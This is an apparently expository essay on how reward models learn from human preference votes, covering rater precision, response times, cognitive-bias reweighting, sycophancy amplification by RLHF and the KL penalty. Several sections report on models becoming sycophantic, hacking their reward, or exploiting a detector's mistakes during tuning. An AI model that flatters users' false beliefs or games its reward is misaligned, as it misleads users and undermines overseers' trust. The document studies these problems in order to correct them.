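*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model to explain why times help. Evidence starts at zero, drifts in the direction of the better answer at a rate equal to the reward gap, and fluctuates randomly along the way. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The resulting choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The average end point equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time, so

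$$r_A - r_B = \frac{\text{average end point}}{\text{average time}}$$

For example, with a gap of 2, people choose A 88% of the time, the average end point is 0.38 and the average time is 0.19. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on the same link between how fast people choose and how strong their preference is, and proposes a training method that tolerates small errors in the model of response times.

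Xing recommends recording response times to distinguish close answers from hidden differences. The bar experiment doesn't show that response times can do this, because both bars were in plain view. In the psychological model, they can't if low attention only slows the build-up of evidence. A gap of 0.2 with full attention and a gap of 2 with a tenth of the attention both produce a drift of 0.2, so they lead to the same votes and response times. Response times would help if inattentive raters stopped early instead. A nearly even split would then suggest that raters had missed something if the votes were quick, or that the answers were close if the votes were slow.

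Evidence from AI answers is mixed. Raters in Feng and colleagues' study took 7.3 minutes per comparison on easy questions and 10.4 minutes on hard ones, so on average they slowed down when answers were similar. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the time spent on each comparison can improve a reward model. Its method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference appears to be, then trains the model to put a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the preference is stronger. When the signal is response time, it ranks comparisons only against others by the same rater. On simulated data, the method performed as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

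On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 raters and four votes on each pair, response times didn't help. The researchers suggest that having raters also rate several qualities and justify their choices may have obscured the signal. Using raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters raised it the most, by 3.0 points. But agreement depends on precision multiplied by the gap in value, just as vote shares do, so it can't be used to tell whether a divided vote comes from two similar answers or from an error that most raters missed.

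## Can a better model of rater noise correct what the system learns?

Ordinary reward models treat every vote as equally reliable. Several newer methods estimate how precise each rater is, or how far to trust each vote, and fit the rewards accordingly. These methods help when raters make independent errors and some are much more careful than others. They can't remove a bias that most raters share without evidence of the bias from something other than the votes.

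### The cost of overestimating precision

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a learning system assumes the wrong precision. Simulated people gave a robot five pieces of feedback on how to move through a grid of coloured cells, in the form of demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, or decisions about when to stop the robot. Before acting, the robot had to infer which of 1,000 reward functions the people had in mind. When people were much noisier than the default precision of 1 implies, the robot did badly with the default, but with a fitted precision it did almost as well as with the true one. Underestimating precision did much less harm than overestimating it.

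Overestimating rater precision can make a system confident in the wrong answer, while underestimating it only leaves the system less sure than it could be. Suppose a system is told that one of two answers, A or B, is better by 1 unit, and it starts with even odds on each. Each vote moves its log odds by the precision it assumes. After five votes that split three to two for B, a system that assumes a precision of 0.5 puts the chance that B is better at 62%, and one that assumes 3 puts it at 95%. Yet if the true precision is 0.5 and A is better, B still wins a majority of five votes 28% of the time.

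In this example the system is given the size of the gap, but a reward model has to learn it. If the model overestimates every rater's precision by a factor of two, each learned gap is half as large as it should be, and halving τ corrects this. Uneven errors are harder to correct, because no single τ can offset an assumed precision that is too high for some raters and too low for others.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated precision by asking people to pursue a reward function that the researchers already knew. Five responses for each of four known functions were enough to estimate it. Fitting precision this way also helped when simulated people erred systematically by caring too much about immediate rewards or the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about their luck. Even where it helped, a robot with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

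People may also be more precise with one kind of feedback than another, so each kind needs its own calibration. The estimate of their precision affects which kind to ask for. The robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when people were imprecise, and more from demonstrations when they were precise.

### Estimating precision for each rater

A developer who records which rater cast each vote can estimate raters' relative precision without knowing any correct answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between scoring the items using its current estimates of precision and checking how closely each rater's choices follow those scores. If a rater compares 20 pairs whose scores differ by 1 and picks the higher-scoring item 14 times, that rater's estimated precision is log(14/6), or 0.85. A rater who picks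 it 10 times gets a precision of zero and no longer affects the scores. A rater who usually picks the lower-scoring item gets a negative precision, and the method treats each of that rater's votes as evidence for the other item.

The researchers tested this on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 online workers about which of two people in photographs was older. Modelling precision raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps, which left few unreliable workers to detect. The researchers then added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately chose wrongly. As these grew to 44% of the workforce, ordinary Bradley-Terry got much worse, while the methods that modelled precision held up best.

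Such estimates need a reasonable number of votes per rater. When the researchers spread a fixed number of simulated votes over more workers, every method became less accurate. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with sparse data by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own value} + (1-w) \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V+S}$$

V measures how much raters really differ, and S is the sampling variance of the rater's own value. If V and S are equal, a rater whose own value is 2 in a population that averages 1 gets an estimate of 1.5. With four times as many ratings, S falls to a quarter and the estimate rises to 1.8.

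Raj applied this to 1,394 people in PRISM who had scored at least six answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, the method estimated a slope and an offset that convert the model's reward into that person's score. The typical prediction error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred didn't change, because shifting or stretching one person's scores leaves their order the same. The slope also depends on how people use the scale, so it isn't a pure measure of precision.

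For raters with no voting history, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) predicts precision from characteristics such as age. To separate precision from reward, it has to assume that part of the precision formula is known in advance. Raj's results give some reason to doubt that such characteristics predict much. Raj tested six characteristics against the slopes and offsets. Only gender had a statistically significant relationship after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

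The form of the noise matters too. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows Bradley-Terry with some probability and otherwise picks at random. A rater who pays attention 80% of the time chooses even an obviously better answer only 90% of the time. Under the usual precision formula, errors disappear as the gap in quality between the answers grows, so a developer who uses that formula for an inattentive rater will underestimate large gaps.

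All these methods assume that raters share one underlying reward, so they can mistake disagreement for incompetence. If seven raters consistently prefer concise answers and three consistently prefer detailed ones, a model that allows negative precision can fit every vote by treating the three as adversaries. It then counts their votes for detail as evidence for concision, so a 70/30 split is treated as unanimity. Similarly, if most raters share a bias toward confident-sounding answers, the few who check the facts will look unreliable.

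### Precision for a single response

Careful people can still show familiar cognitive biases. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers the assumed precision of individual votes that appear to reflect such a bias.

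Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response is biased. The vote's precision is then

$$b = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply precision falls around it. With the values in the larger experiment, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a D of 0.2 gives a precision of 0.998 and a D of 0.6 gives 0.002. The formula therefore works almost like a filter that keeps the votes the judge trusts and drops the rest.

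Suppose three raters choose a biased response and a fourth chooses the correct one, and the judge assigns them these two values of D. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts the biased response ahead by 1.10, while the weighted fit puts the correct response ahead by 5.6.

This reversal is possible because precision depends on which response the rater chose. The method therefore isn't really a model of noisy choice, in which the probabilities of the two possible votes must sum to one. With a gap of 5.6, the formula gives 99.6% for one vote and 49.7% for the other. One of the researchers' tests confirms that the reversal relies on this dependence. On the smaller of their two datasets, accuracy was 54.6% when precision depended on the chosen response, 9.4% when it depended only on whether the question invites bias, and 9.9% when it was fixed. Lowering the precision of both possible votes weakens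 a biased majority but doesn't reverse it.

The larger experiment used questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Simulated raters preferred the biased response three times as often as the correct one. The researchers then trained a reward model and tuned Mistral-7B. The tuned model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before tuning and about 1.7% when tuning used a fixed precision. Fixed precisions from 0.1 to 1 all failed, as did random ones. Accuracy on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

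These results depend on the judge's accuracy. On 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy over the baseline by more than 80 percentage points. On four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it systematically picked the wrong side. No people voted in the experiment, and every question had a least biased answer that served as the truth. The baselines were fixed and random precisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the votes added anything to the judge's own verdicts. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model decides which human preferences to discount.

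### What tuning does to a shared bias

If answer A is truly better than answer B by 1 unit, unbiased raters with a precision of 0.5 choose A 62% of the time. If the raters also share a bias towards B of 0.8 in log odds, perhaps because B sounds more confident, the log odds of choosing A become 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and they choose B 57% of the time.

The table compares this bias with independent slips that flip 20% of unbiased votes. The reference policy gives each answer half the time.

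| Source of error | Raters choose A | Model gives A at τ = 1 | Model gives A at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision only | 62% | 62% | 99% |
| Low precision and 20% flips | 57% | 57% | 95% |
| Low precision and shared bias | 43% | 43% | 5% |

Slips shrink A's lead without reversing it, and a small τ more than restores it. The bias reverses the lead, and the same small τ then turns a 57% majority for the worse answer into 95% of the model's output. The penalty works the same way whether a small lead comes from a real preference or from bias.

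A more accurate estimate of precision makes this case worse. A developer who learned that b is 0.5 and divided by it to recover the true gap would conclude that B is better by 0.6. At τ = 1, the model would then give B 65% of the time instead of 57%.

### How tuning amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which tuning increases it. Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing with the user on some prompt. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over its agreeing answers, and $M_0$ the average over its correcting ones. The best policy under the KL penalty changes the rate of agreement by

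$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. When τ is large, that means agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but when τ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can determine which is larger. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and 5% have a reward of 3. If the two kinds of answer start out equally likely, tuning raises agreement to 58% at τ = 1 but lowers it to 26% at τ = 0.5.

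When tuning is weak, a reference policy confident of the facts leaves almost nothing to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues make this point, but it does not hold when tuning is strong. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time and agreeing answers receive 0.5 more reward, agreement rises to only 1.6% under weak tuning (τ = 1) but to 60% under strong tuning (τ = 0.1).

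The bias enters through votes that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. When the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average log odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer equal the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. Agreement can therefore win most votes and still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 70% of the time in nine out of ten cases, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is dangerous and they choose it only once in 3,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of the votes overall, but its average reward is slightly lower.

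When Bradley-Terry doesn't fit, even the average log odds can mispredict which kind of answer the fitted rewards favour. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%, so their preferences form a cycle. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.066. The researchers prove that this can't happen if the votes favour agreement strongly enough relative to the model's error. If the votes and the model's predictions all lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a margin of more than about 0.22 in log odds is enough.

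To test how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with three public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Tuning acts on each prompt separately, so it can still increase sycophancy on those prompts even though the rewards favoured correction on most. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on the prompts where rewards favoured agreement and lowered it on the others.

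The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging style. The researchers didn't control for length or tone.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\!\Big\{0,\; \tau \log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\Big\}$$

In the example where agreement rose to 58%, a penalty of 0.33 brings it back to 50%. Of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the penalized policy is the closest to the ordinary tuned policy in KL divergence. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the reference policy. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during tuning. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction in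 a full training run, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Does the KL penalty limit over-optimization?

The shared-bias example shows how the KL penalty can both help and hurt. Suppose the shared bias towards B affects only half of all prompts, precision is 0.5 on every prompt, and the reference policy is even.

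| τ | Gives A on unbiased prompts | Gives A on biased prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 43% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 23% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As τ falls, the model at first gives the better answer more often, then less often, although its measured reward keeps rising. A well-chosen penalty keeps the model near the peak. But the peak is only 56%, and at that point the model does worse on the biased prompts than it did before tuning. Removing the bias would let the model give A almost every time on both kinds of prompt.

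Recent experiments show that the KL penalty has drawbacks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) states that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, but also restricts what the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but that dropping it makes hacking more likely when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model judge.

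Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the training gradient instead. They argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer causes an implausibly large change in reward, and that a gradient penalty steers training towards flatter regions. In their experiments, this beat a KL penalty on mathematics and on human-preference tasks, where a GPT model judged the results. Their proofs assume continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and don't rule out convergence to a region that is flat but wrong. A bias that raters share may well produce such a region. If raters favour a confident tone on every topic, the reward can rise smoothly with confidence, with no sharp peak to avoid.

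Reference resets periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round of tuning reaches its optimum, n rounds at the same τ have the same effect as one round at τ/n. In the biased example, ten rounds at τ = 1 would take B from 50% to 95%. A developer who resets the reference therefore can't rely on the nominal τ to limit bias.

Correcting the reward can let a policy move further from the reference policy before it fails. Raj tuned a model on PRISM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the original reward, performance collapsed once the divergence reached 1.0, but it held up with a reward adjusted for raters' different scales, even though the adjustment had not changed accuracy on pairs.

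### Better models or better rating conditions?

The studies of precision suggest that a rater model has less to correct when raters are careful or the task is easy. In the photograph dataset, once careless workers were screened out, a rater model could gain only 0.2 percentage points. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting precision helped with demonstrations, which participants gave through deliberately slippery controls. It mattered less for comparisons, which were easy enough that people answered almost optimally.

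Better rating conditions can also change what raters know, which reweighting votes can't do. Whether extra care is enough to correct a bias depends on its source. If the pull towards B in the worked example is a habit that stays at 0.8 however carefully people read, doubling their real precision to 1 raises A's share of the vote from 43% to 55%. But the same 43% could come from raters who believe a false statement that makes B seem 1.6 units better than it is. Doubling their precision then lowers A's share to 35%, because they follow the mistaken belief more closely. Giving raters more time therefore helps with the habit, but correcting the false belief requires a search tool, a fact-check or an expert.

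There is little direct evidence on these remedies. Horter and colleagues cite research that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, but they didn't vary the time raters had. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share a false belief stated in the prompt. Assigning the comparison to someone else would be easy, but they haven't tested it either. Response times are easy to record, but on real comparisons of AI answers they have so far been of little use for training.

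A developer can combine the two approaches by measuring a bias under controlled conditions and then building it into the model. For example, raters could compare answers that experts consider equally good but that differ in tone. If raters choose the more confident answer 69% of the time, its tone raises its log odds of being chosen by 0.8. Removing this effect from the earlier vote changes A's log odds from −0.3 to 0.5, which restores A's lead. The correction works only if tone has the same effect on ordinary pairs as on the test pairs, and experts would need to judge some ordinary pairs to check this.
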